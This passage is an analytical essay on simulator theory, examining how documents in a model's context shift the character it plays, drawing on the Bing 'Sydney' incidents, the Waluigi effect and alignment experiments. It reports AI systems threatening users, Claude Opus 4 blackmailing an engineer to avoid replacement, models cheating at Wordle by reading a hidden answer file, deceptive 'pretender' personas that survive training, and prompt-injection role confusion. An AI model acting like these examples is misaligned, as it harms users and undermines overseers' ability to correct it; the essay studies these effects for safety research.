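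Suppose the heater agent's context is a diary in which a conscientious new employee rounds a figure in the company's favour, then does a colleague a small favour, then signs something without reading it. The employee is still basically honest. If someone asked the agent whether it intended to falsify the returns report, it could truthfully say no. But diaries that begin with small lapses tend to go on to more serious ones, so the agent has become more likely to falsify the report. In the notation of the previous section, p(c | x) can stay high for an honest character while the setting s affects the next action directly. This would be a problem for developers, who could examine the agent's values before the task and find nothing wrong.

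One could object that the employee was corruptible from the start, so this is still character inference. The two descriptions are hard to distinguish when the moral decline is gradual, but easier to distinguish when the outcome depends on luck or on other people.

In one such experiment, by Marks and colleagues, a user tells the Assistant that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means working out a probability with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, and the model finishes the user's sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

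The Assistant doesn't control the coin, and the words are the user's, so if the Assistant's preferences matter here, they affect text outside its own turns. The narrative explanation is that the model has learned to expect situations to turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues also consider that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the network itself has acquired preferences, and they don't think the result decides between these explanations. Whichever is right, post-training produced this bias. A depressing diary might change what happens in a story in a similar way, but the coin experiment doesn't test that.

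### Sydney reads about itself

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot could search the web before answering, and the results went into its context. Soon some of those results were about the chatbot itself. This was an early, unplanned case of a model's context containing documents about the character it was playing.

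Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its instructions, which gave its codename, Sydney, and described its rules as "confidential and permanent". He posted them on Twitter, and some days later asked the chatbot what it thought of him. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces one exchange, in which the chatbot searched for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat" before replying. The reply called him curious and intelligent but also a threat to its "integrity and safety", mentioned his tweets about its rules, and ranked those rules above not harming him. The reply also stated that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* quotes a similar reply.

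Other testers had similar experiences. When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked about an article on such attacks, the chatbot called it a hoax by someone who wanted to harm it. It later named von Hagen and another student as people who had harmed it. Harrison Dupré reports in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that it called a journalist "the culprit and the enemy" because of an article about its behaviour. When given a link to Willison's post, it replied that Willison had made up the conversation for entertainment.

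Simulator theory explains this as the model continuing a story. The search results describe a machine with secret rules and people on the internet who have exposed them, which would make a good opening for science fiction. The machine has the same name as the chatbot, and in such a story it would probably be aggrieved. The chatbot's earlier replies then add to the evidence about which character it is playing, as a log does. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) recounts how the chatbot declared its love for the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave detailed advice and then went back to declaring its love. It would be very unlikely to do that in a new conversation about garden tools.

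But von Hagen's case has a simpler explanation. The chatbot had been told to keep its rules confidential, and it learned from the web that he had published them. A character that already cared about its rules would see him as a threat without becoming a different character. His question also invited a confrontation, since he asked whether protecting the rules mattered more than not harming him. The Tom's Hardware reporter similarly asked who had harmed the chatbot and what it wanted to do about it.

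The hostility may also be older than the news coverage. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. After the user compared Sydney to a robot named Sofia and threatened to report its rudeness, Sydney replied with the words in Mollman's title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, covers the same complaint and quotes Microsoft confirming that it had tested in India a chat feature based on earlier models. If the replies are genuine, the articles of February 2023 can't have created Sydney's hostility, though they may have given it new targets.

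Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributes the problem partly to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and partly to the model's tendency to reflect the tone of the questions. Reflecting a user's tone is one way for context to shape a character. Confusion in long sessions doesn't fit von Hagen's exchange very well, because the threatening reply was probably the chatbot's first. It opened with "This is Bing", a phrase the leaked rules reserved for the beginning of a conversation.

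Other explanations start from how Microsoft built the chatbot. Willison suspected that the company had relied on written instructions instead of the training from human feedback that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. In a comment beneath *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that Sydney was a hastily tuned GPT-4 without that training, and that web results made it more unpredictable. Gwern later wrote that the guess about training had proved right. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) likewise attributes the persona to a strange, long system prompt and probably to imperfect tuning. These explanations are compatible with simulator theory, because weak post-training would give the intended Assistant a lower prior, and the web pages and the user's questions would then have more influence on which character the model played.

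We can't tell from the published transcripts how much the web pages contributed, because people shared the strangest conversations. A Microsoft executive told NPR that these were a handful among about a million tester previews. A better test would have given the chatbot pages about an attack on another company's chatbot. Those pages should not have made it hostile if it was only reacting to what von Hagen had done to it, but they might have if a story about a persecuted machine was enough.

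Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, and the chatbot began to decline questions about itself. On the simulator account these measures were sensible because they left the chatbot with a shorter record of its own behaviour and fewer occasions to read about Sydney. They would also have helped if Microsoft was right about long sessions.

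## What kinds of content should shift the character most?

Microsoft's limit of five exchanges reduced the amount of text that could influence Sydney. But on the simulator account, a passage's influence depends on its likelihood ratio, so one odd sentence can outweigh forty pages of minutes. The theorists have made several predictions of this kind, mostly about training or how to write a good prompt. We can derive others from the odds rule by adding an assumption or two, but these are a weaker test of the theory, because a failed prediction might only mean that an added assumption was wrong.

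### How surely the text is about the agent

A memo about a dishonest clerk is good evidence about the clerk and poor evidence about anyone else. Let L be the likelihood ratio that a passage would have if it described the agent, and let q be the probability, before the model reads it, that a passage in this position describes the agent. If passages about other people carry no information about the agent, the passage's actual ratio is roughly

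q × L + (1 − q)

With L = 5, the ratio is 5 if the passage certainly concerns the agent, 3 if there is an even chance that it does, and 1.4 if the chance is one in ten.

This formula is derived rather than taken from the theorists. It implies that the agent's own earlier words and actions should shift the character most, followed by documents that name the agent, documents about an agent in a similar job, and documents about strangers.

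The paperclip case and the "Sure, here's" attacks fit the top of this ranking, since in both a few words in the Assistant's own turn changed what followed. The same remark about a secret goal should have much less effect in a colleague's email. If a model read such an email and began hiding a plan to make paperclips, that would be evidence against the ranking. An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished transcript as its own should be affected nearly as much as one that reads its own log. But a model that merely repeats patterns would also give its own turns extra weight, so a strong effect from those turns doesn't by itself favour character inference.

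The evidence about names is better, although it comes from training. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. In a similar experiment, Hua and colleagues trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

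Both experiments changed the network's parameters, but a document in the context does not. Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect similar effects from context. They cite work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors", directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. In that work, training data, system prompts and examples in the context all moved the model along the same directions. Under the derived ranking, a news story about a misbehaving assistant should therefore affect an agent more when the assistant in the story shares the agent's name. Experimenters could test this easily by changing only the name in the story.

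### Deeds, claims and telling details

Marks and colleagues predict that training on an example in which the Assistant gives response y to input x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This explains why models trained to slip security holes into code have later expressed a wish to harm people. A malicious programmer might often sabotage a user's code, which a competent, well-meaning one rarely does.

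The odds rule extends this to documents in the context, where an action should usually be stronger evidence than a statement about someone's traits. In the employee example, hiding a defect had a ratio of 60 in favour of the concealer. A line in the agent's notes such as "I always put customers first" has a ratio close to 1 if concealers write it about as often as faithful employees do. A confession is an exception, because few honest employees would write "I lied to the auditors".

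An action should shift the character less when the situation explains it. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer will write it too, and the ratio falls towards 1. When researchers trained a model on the same examples of insecure code but changed the user's request to ask explicitly for the flaws, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. If the same reasoning holds for documents, a log of misfiled safety complaints should shift an agent's character less when it also contains an order to file them that way. The agent might still obey the order, so experimenters would have to look for the shift in a different task.

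A detail can shift the character a lot even if its subject seems unimportant. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Bird names have nothing to do with politics, but hardly anyone today uses the old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a given name appears in one in a thousand lists of birds from the 1880s and one in a million modern ones. One mention of it then favours a nineteenth-century author by a ratio of 1,000. A remark that the bird sings beautifully has a ratio of about 1, however often the author repeats it.

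The most influential line in an office document may be a dull one. A note that complaints go "in the other drawer until the inspector leaves" should shift the character more than a value statement about integrity or several pages of general cynicism, because only a few companies would write it. Marks and colleagues make this prediction about telling details for training, and extending it to memos is an inference.

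At least one result is awkward for the view that stated traits are weak evidence. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models a prompt describing them as a safety monitor. On one set of attacks, this raised the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. A short version raised it by only half as much. The prompt assigned the models a role without showing them any safe behaviour. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow such prompts. If the models are obeying an instruction, the same description in a memo about a third party should have little effect. If it had just as much effect there, a character's actions would be no stronger evidence than claims about its traits.

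### Jane, who has an IQ of 9000

A base model will often answer a plain question wrongly, because wrong answers often follow questions on the internet. If asked which colour angers a bull, it may well answer red, and a better predictor is more likely to repeat the misconception. People therefore learned to begin their prompts by praising the character who will answer. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives an example in which Bob asks Alice for the capital of France. The prompt says that Alice is smart and honest, never repeats misconceptions, and is sitting in the Bodleian Library in Oxford with an online encyclopaedia. The praise normally helps, since characters described this way are more likely to answer correctly.

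Some users wrote much more extreme prompts, describing somebody like Jane, who has an IQ of 9000, a computer of unlimited power and perfect honesty. Nardo argues that Jane will make more mistakes than Alice. A truthful narrator would hardly describe anyone that way, so the narrator is probably writing fiction, and much fiction is bad. Nardo quotes Yudkowsky, who says such writers mention that their genius speaks a dozen languages and show a victory over a supposed grandmaster, but still make the genius blunder whenever it suits the plot.

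Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that before the phrase about her IQ, the probability of a truthful narrator is 0.7 and the probability of fiction is 0.3. Characters like Jane answer correctly 95% of the time in truthful text and 60% of the time in fiction. The expected accuracy is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

or about 85%. Now suppose that the phrase is a thousand times likelier in fiction. The odds on fiction rise from 0.3 to 0.7 to 300 to 0.7, which leaves a truthful narrator with a probability of about 0.002. The expected accuracy becomes

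0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.60 ≈ 0.60

so the extravagant praise has cost Jane about 25 percentage points.

Most of that loss would occur even if the phrase were only ten times likelier in fiction, instead of a thousand times. Accuracy would still fall to about 67%. More praise can't restore the accuracy, because the praise has made a truthful Jane so improbable that even if she never made a mistake, expected accuracy would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A prohibition might similarly backfire, if writers tend to mention rules that somebody is about to break.

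The argument fits base models best. Post-training may have made fiction a much less likely reading of a request for help, but a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would still raise its probability from 1% to 91%. A modern assistant is better protected by its ability to give the correct capital of France under either reading. The effect should therefore persist mainly on questions that are hard for the model.

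*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more modest praise by telling six models that they were world-class experts and then giving them difficult questions, including PhD-level ones in biology, physics and chemistry. On those science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy. Telling a model that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced accuracy. Simulator theory should predict roughly this if the Assistant already plays a knowledgeable character, since praise would add little and a toddler would know much less. When the prompt made one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in about 10 of every 25 trials, usually on the grounds that its role lacked the relevant expertise.

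Hu and colleagues did find that praise can lower accuracy. On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a brief expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with its recall of facts. That explanation does not require a fictional narrator, and an expert in mathematics is a plausible character. A direct test of Nardo's argument would compare two descriptions of equal length, one plausible and one absurd. If accuracy fell equally with both, absurdity would not explain the drop.

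### Why a writer can't vouch for the text from inside it

Telling the model that the narrator is reliable helps only if that statement is itself credible. Nardo opens the story about Jane by assuring the reader that it is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual", but this sentence is no more credible than the one about Jane's IQ.

Nardo borrows a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, *il n'y a pas de hors-texte*, often translated as "there is no outside-text". An outside-text is something like a preface or the blurb on a book's cover, which readers normally take as a reliable statement about the story, so a falsehood there would be a lie rather than fiction. On Nardo's reading, Derrida denies that any text has this special standing, because the reader has to interpret the preface too. A language model likewise has to interpret everything in its prompt, so an assurance there is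 evidence like any other sentence.

In the numerical example, fiction was about 430 times as probable as a truthful narrator after Jane's IQ appeared. To restore the original odds, the assurance would have to be a thousand times more likely in truthful text than in fiction. Since honest records seldom open that way, it may well make fiction even more probable. A second sentence vouching for the first would have the same problem.

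By this argument, a writer can't make a sentence reliable merely by saying that it is. But some text is hard for the wrong writer to produce, and such text can be excellent evidence. The most practical example is the markers that chat software places around the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. If the software removes imitations from incoming documents, the writer of a memo can't forge a marker, so a genuine marker has a likelihood of zero under the hypothesis that the memo's writer put it there. The marker is still part of the context, but for that writer it works as an outside-text.

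Markers show who supplied a text but not whether it is true, so a developer who writes that the Assistant has an IQ of 9000 faces the same difficulty as anyone else. Models also don't always rely on markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by its markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model that seemed to have learned to tell the developer's instructions from the user's, but had actually learned which kinds of task usually come from developers. Further training on an augmented set of examples raised its score on one group of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%, so developers can reduce such shortcuts. Until they do, a document written in the Assistant's manner may count partly as the Assistant's own words, which would raise q in the earlier formula.

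### A prompt as an observation of a world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to whole worlds. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that carries text from the world onto the internet and then into the training data, and a prompt is something the camera has recorded. The model infers what state of the world would most probably have produced that recording, then predicts what the camera would record next.

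A user can condition the model on an observation but not directly on a fact. Putting "this company never hides a complaint" into the context restricts the model to worlds in which somebody wrote that sentence, and in some of those worlds the company may still hide complaints. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an article that merely contains the words "New York Times" from one that appeared on the newspaper's website.

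Hubinger and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 to show how much a label can change what a model writes. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. They then presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, a research organisation that works on this problem, and added a heading for an introduction. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. It had inferred a more confident author, but there was no sign that it had found a better answer. They note that post-training makes the example harder to interpret.

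The inference also depends on the information the model already has. Given a document showing that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he wanted to be near his family. If the model has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake becomes a better explanation. So the same document could shift two models in different directions, even if both update correctly.

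Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding independent observations when a text might be a joke or fiction. Their example is a post presenting a definitive textbook on AI alignment, which could be real or an April Fools' joke. The user could add that the post was still up on other days, that reliable newspapers had reported it, and that researchers had endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. Each observation would be hard to explain if the book were a joke. Repeating the title ten times would add almost nothing, and even separate examples should matter less once the context has largely determined the character.

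Under the odds rule, the possibility that documents were staged limits how far they can shift the character. Suppose an agent reads five memos, each with a ratio of 5 in favour of the concealer. If the memos are independent, their combined ratio is 5⁵, or 3,125. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a tester wrote all five, and that a tester would be as likely to produce such a set as a company full of concealers. The combined ratio is then only about 97, and further memos can't raise it above 100, because the tester would write them whatever the agent was like.

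Hubinger and colleagues raise the same suspicion about prompts. If an observation is unlikely enough, the model may infer that somebody wrote it as a prompt, because that explains it better than the events it describes. This leads to the prediction that the most lurid document should not be the most effective at making an agent act like a corrupt employee. A memo in which the directors toast the deaths of their customers is more likely to come from a thriller or a test than from a real office, where a tired remark about the inspector's drawer would be more plausible. The lurid memo might still change the agent's behaviour, but by making the agent play a character in a thriller or someone who knows they are being tested.

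### When the likeliest author is an AI

Some text is evidence that an AI wrote it, whatever name is on it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 exceptional people would have played it, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve and write more of what is online, other good work also becomes more likely to come from an AI. A user who asks a predictive model for a brilliant report may therefore get its prediction of what an AI would write.

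Hubinger and colleagues also had an earlier GPT-3.5 model write an essay on the future of AI, and the model ended it by stating that the writer was an AI. When they put the words "This article was written by" at the top instead, the model supplied the name Sophia. One explanation is that the model treated its own bland essay as evidence of an AI author. Another is that articles tend to mention their author at the end only when an AI wrote them. Post-training may also have taught the model to call itself an AI.

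Their main worry is a hostile AI that can fake any observation. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that such an AI already exists, and a user asks for a document that had a one-in-a-billion chance of coming from ordinary human work. If the hostile AI would certainly have produced that document, it is a thousand times more likely than a human to be the author. The model would then try to write what a hostile AI would write. This argument matters for requests at the edge of what humans can do, but much less for a heater company's memos, which are not especially improbable and which a hostile AI would have no particular reason to fake.

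Much of a working agent's context may come from AI systems, including summaries and messages from other agents. Under the odds rule, one more sign of AI authorship shouldn't shift the character much, because the Assistant is already an AI. But a log in which another AI quietly ignores its instructions is evidence about how AIs behave in this setting, so it should shift the agent more than the same log attributed to a human clerk.

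### Familiar plots about AI

Models have read about many fictional AIs, and Marks and colleagues point out that a lot of these, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models. The Assistant can draw on such characters, as the paperclip goal suggested, so a familiar kind of AI starts with a high prior in the odds rule. The prior affects how probable a passage can make a character, even when the likelihood ratio is the same. A passage with a ratio of 5 raises a character with a prior of 20% to 56%, but one with a prior of 0.01% to only 0.05%. A few hints should therefore be enough to bring out an AI that resists being shut down, while a writer would need many pages to establish an AI that is secretly loyal to a town in Portugal.

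Anthropic has blamed such plots for Claude Opus 4's behaviour in a test scenario where the model faced replacement and blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs. The company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes some of the evidence. When the company ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came largely from the pre-trained model and that post-training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had failed to remove it.

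That result traces the behaviour to pre-training but doesn't show that stories caused it. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although nothing in the documents resembled the test. Because the experiment combined the stories with the principles, either could have caused most of the drop.

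Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models misbehave more, and extra documents about well-behaved ones cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects without removing them. This is good evidence that the stories in a model's training data help set the prior, but the experiment did not test the effect of documents in the context.

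The agent's name may affect which prior applies. According to the science news site IFLScience, Anthropic's researchers noticed that Claude was slightly more likely to attempt blackmail when the scenario gave it another name, such as Alex. They suspected that a fictional name detached the model from its safety training and made it act as if it were in a drama. On the simulator account, the name "Claude" is evidence for the character that Anthropic trained, while "Alex" could be an AI character from a thriller. The effect was small, and an unfamiliar name might also matter simply because the safety training contained fewer examples with it.

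Developers are also most likely to train against familiar plots. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. The prior that matters for a deployed agent is the one after post-training, and it may no longer be highest for the best-known plot.

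### The predictions in order of strength

The ranking below compares passages that are otherwise alike. A revealing enough detail about a stranger could shift the character more than an uninformative line in the agent's own log.

| Type of content | Predicted strength | Reason | Result that would count against it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier actions, when nobody ordered them | Very strong | They certainly concern the agent, and few other characters would take them | The same actions have equal effect in a stranger's log | Derived |
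| A detail that only one sort of speaker would produce | Strong | It is very improbable under the alternatives | Generic remarks on the same subject shift the agent as much | Marks and colleagues, for training |
| A familiar AI plot that fits the agent's situation | Strong, unless training has targeted it | The character starts with a high prior | Equally strong hints of an unfamiliar plot work as well | Marks and colleagues; the comparison is derived |
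| A document that names or closely resembles the agent | Moderate to strong | It probably concerns the agent | Changing the name and the job makes no difference | Derived |
| Several independent accounts | Moderate, up to a ceiling | Their ratios multiply until a single hidden author explains them all | Copies of one account count as much as separate ones | Hubinger and colleagues; the ceiling is derived |
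| A log that probably came from another AI | Weak to moderate | It shows how AIs behave in this setting | A human byline leaves the effect unchanged | Derived |
| A trait that someone merely asserts | Weak | Many kinds of speaker make the same claim | Claims in a memo change conduct as much as recorded deeds do | Derived |
| Repetition of the same passage | Close to none | Each copy is about equally likely under every character | The effect keeps growing with every copy | Derived |
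| An assurance that the text is true | Weak, and may backfire | Truthful writers seldom give one | Bare assurances reliably make the model trust absurd text | Nardo |
| Extravagant praise | Backfires on hard questions | It makes fiction the likeliest source | Accuracy holds steady or rises as praise of equal length grows more absurd | Nardo |

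## Do rules and praise call up the opposite character?

Nardo argues that extravagant praise backfires because it makes the model more likely to continue the text as fiction. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* extends this concern to plain rules and modest praise. It claims that once developers have trained a model to have a desirable property, users can more easily bring out the exact opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the hero Luigi. If the claim is right, it matters a good deal for agents, because their instructions consist largely of rules and descriptions of good conduct.

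In Nardo's example, Alice tells Bob that she hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees, mocks France and praises the full English breakfast. He may really hate croissants, or he may love them and hide it, perhaps because he lives under a tyranny that controls what people eat for breakfast. The text fits both versions of Bob, so according to simulator theory the model gives each some probability. A single line from a fellow rebel might then bring out the Bob who loves croissants.

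### Why a description might summon its reverse

Rules often appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Nardo points out that this is true outside fiction too. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants should make a reader expect such discussions, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that there are gangs.

This inference is sound, but it relies on comparing the forum with forums in general. Hardly any forum discusses pink elephants, and a moderator would be unlikely to ban the subject unless somebody had raised it. If the reader already knew that the members were obsessed with pink elephants, the rule would reveal little about their interests and would mainly make the discussions rarer. So a rule should backfire mainly when the conduct was improbable beforehand. Genre also matters. Staff handbooks list rules for pages without showing anyone breaking them, and a developer's instructions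 look more like a handbook than like the first page of a dystopian novel.

Nardo also argues that once a prompt has specified a polite assistant, specifying its rude opposite takes little more information. We can describe a character as a list of traits, each with a sign and a strength, such as polite +0.8 or deceitful −0.2. Most of the information goes into specifying what politeness and deceit are, while reversing a sign takes perhaps a single bit.

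Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the polite assistant has a prior probability of one in a million and its rude double has one in ten million. A prompt then describes the assistant as polite. Writers always describe the polite assistant this way, and they describe the double this way one time in ten, when it is pretending to be polite. If the prompt rules out every other character, the double's probability rises from one in ten million to about 1%. The double has become far easier to elicit, as Nardo says. But the polite assistant now has the other 99%, and the prompt has ruled out all other rude characters, so rudeness as a whole may well have become less likely.

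A commenter on the post makes a similar objection, arguing that OpenAI's training made mean behaviour harder to elicit from ChatGPT, and that people noticed the exceptions more because they had become rare. The commenter also doubts that the sign is always a small part of a description, since a prompt can name Captain Picard of *Star Trek* in two tokens and needs a third to make him evil.

Finally, stories pair heroes with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, live simply and love dogs. A reader who has met them can half predict Cruella De Vil, who is cruel, loves money and wants fur. As an argument about the Assistant's own conduct, this is Nardo's weakest, because Roger doesn't turn into Cruella. It implies that an antagonist will appear somewhere, and in an agent's transcript that could be a customer or another agent. The Assistant itself is at risk of becoming the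 antagonist only if the story's hero turns out to be a villain. Commenters disagreed about how common such plots are compared with the reverse, as in *Despicable Me*, where the supervillain Gru becomes a loving father.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines the effect much as Nardo does and gives a formal mechanism for it. In that model, several personas combine to produce the system's overall behaviour, and a constraint on the whole system changes the individual personas. Such a mechanism can show that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs.

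### Do long conversations collapse into the hostile character?

Nardo also offers a stronger conjecture, that the hostile characters are attractors, meaning that a long enough conversation will end up with one of them and stay there. Nardo reasons that a sincere character never acts badly, so one rude remark rules it out for good. Polite remarks can't rule out a pretender, because it can act nicely for as long as it likes. If every turn carries some risk of rudeness, a rude turn seems bound to come eventually.

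Several commenters found the mistake, which is that the risk falls with each polite turn. Suppose the model gives even odds to a sincere character who is always polite and a pretender who is rude one turn in ten. The chance that the next turn is rude is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If it is rude, the posterior for the pretender becomes 1. If it is polite, the posterior becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47.4%

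The expected value after the turn is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.474, which is 50%, exactly where it began.

This is the martingale property from the earlier employee example. An ideal predictor's estimate already accounts for everything the next turn might reveal. If the estimate were going to rise on average, the predictor should already have raised it. Here, many small steps towards the sincere character balance a few large jumps to the pretender. The table continues the example.

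| Turns so far | Pretender's probability if all were polite | Chance that the next turn is then rude | Share of all conversations with a rude turn by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 33% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.4% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 49.7% |

No more than half of the conversations ever turn rude, however long they run, because the pretender's prior probability was one half. If it were 2%, no more than 2% would turn rude.

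Nardo connects the asymmetry between the two characters to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average turn gives for the true speaker over an alternative. When the pretender is speaking, the divergence is infinite, because a single rude turn rules out the sincere character. When the sincere character is speaking, each turn multiplies the odds in its favour by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The divergence determines how quickly a text reveals which character is speaking, but has no bearing on how often the speaker is a pretender.

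The jump isn't permanent either if sincere characters are occasionally rude. If they are rude one turn in a thousand, a rude turn favours the pretender by 100 to 1, and about 44 polite turns bring the odds back to even.

### What a short memory changes

In reply to one of these comments, Nardo called the original argument "sloppy" and offered a fix. The calculation assumes that the whole conversation fits in the model's context window, but a real model's window is limited. Once the conversation is longer than the window, the model loses the evidence in the earliest part.

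Nardo's follow-up, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, gives a toy model of this in which characters produce only friendly and unfriendly tokens. The pretender occasionally produces an unfriendly token, and once one is in the context window, the pretender produces only unfriendly tokens. In the long run the window contains only unfriendly tokens, whatever it contained at the start.

We can extend the example in the table by limiting the model to a window of the last ten turns. The model then never has more than ten polite turns as evidence, so the pretender's probability can't fall below 26%, and the chance of a rude turn stays at 2.6%. On average, the first rude turn comes after about 39 more turns. If the pretender stays rude after that, the window soon contains only rude turns.

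The repair works only for short windows. With a 50-turn window, the average wait is about 1,950 turns, and with a 100-turn window it is about 376,000. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* notes that a longer window generally makes such a state harder to leave, but it also makes this one much harder to enter. The repair also needs the exposed pretender to stay rude. If the pretender is still polite nine turns in ten, there is a 35% chance that the next ten turns are all polite and push the rude one out of the window.

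Nardo also accepted that the collapse isn't inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways. For example, it may repeat "the dog and the dog and the dog" indefinitely. *Remarks* says that the hostile characters are not the most likely of these traps.

For an agent on a long task, summaries may matter more than the size of the context window. If a summary omits a hundred routine turns and keeps the one notable lapse, it discards evidence in the selective way that Nardo's argument requires. The updating errors that Falck and colleagues found in real models could also cause drift.

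### The missing return to politeness

Nardo's evidence for the conjecture is the chatbot Sydney. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that in the published transcripts, Sydney goes from friendly to rude but never back. One example is a quarrel that began when a user asked for showtimes for the film *Avatar*.

A commenter replied that the user in that conversation never tried to steer the chatbot back. In other conversations the commenter had seen, the chatbot returned to stock phrases about not knowing how to discuss a topic, and users had to coax it into being rude again. Kevin Roose's exchange about rakes fits Nardo's account better, because the chatbot's helpfulness didn't last.

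But even a real asymmetry within conversations would be weak evidence for the conjecture. In the table's example, a conversation that has turned rude also stays with the pretender, although there is no drift on average. For the conjecture to hold, more conversations must turn rude than the prior predicts. The published transcripts can't show how often conversations turn rude, because they are a selection of the strangest.

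Some reversals go from bad to good. The long comment about Picard also describes a prompt about an AI called VAUNT, which often took over the world by force and then, in about half of the runs, became benevolent around the thirtieth event. This result is also informal, but it is the kind of return a true attractor would prevent.

A more recent experiment did find that misconduct persists. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to the word game Wordle in a file. Three models each played 20 series of ten games, with a memory of the earlier games in the series. The models often played several games before they first cheated by reading the file, but after that they almost always cheated again.

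This looks like a character who has stopped pretending. The model could also have just learned where the file is, because the location stays in its context after it finds the file once. If the character had changed, a model that had read the hidden answer should also cheat more in a different game that required a different trick. Roth and colleagues did not test that in these runs.

### The objection from post-training

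The dispute so far concerns pure predictors, but Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly, can't remove the pretenders. A good pretender behaves well while being rated, so it earns the same rewards as a sincere character. Nardo even suggested that RLHF could make the problem worse.

Commenters answered that training penalises a pretender every time it slips. If training acts roughly like conditioning on good behaviour, a hundred polite turns cut the odds of a pretender who slips one turn in ten by a factor of about 38,000. A pretender who never slips during training keeps the same odds relative to the sincere character. The remaining pretenders are those who turn bad only in situations that training didn't cover. They are dangerous, but a longer chat doesn't by itself make them appear.

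Another comment predicted that the problem would mostly disappear as models were trained on more conversations with AI assistants. The models would learn that these conversations are a separate kind of text, in which the helpful character doesn't turn out to be a villain.

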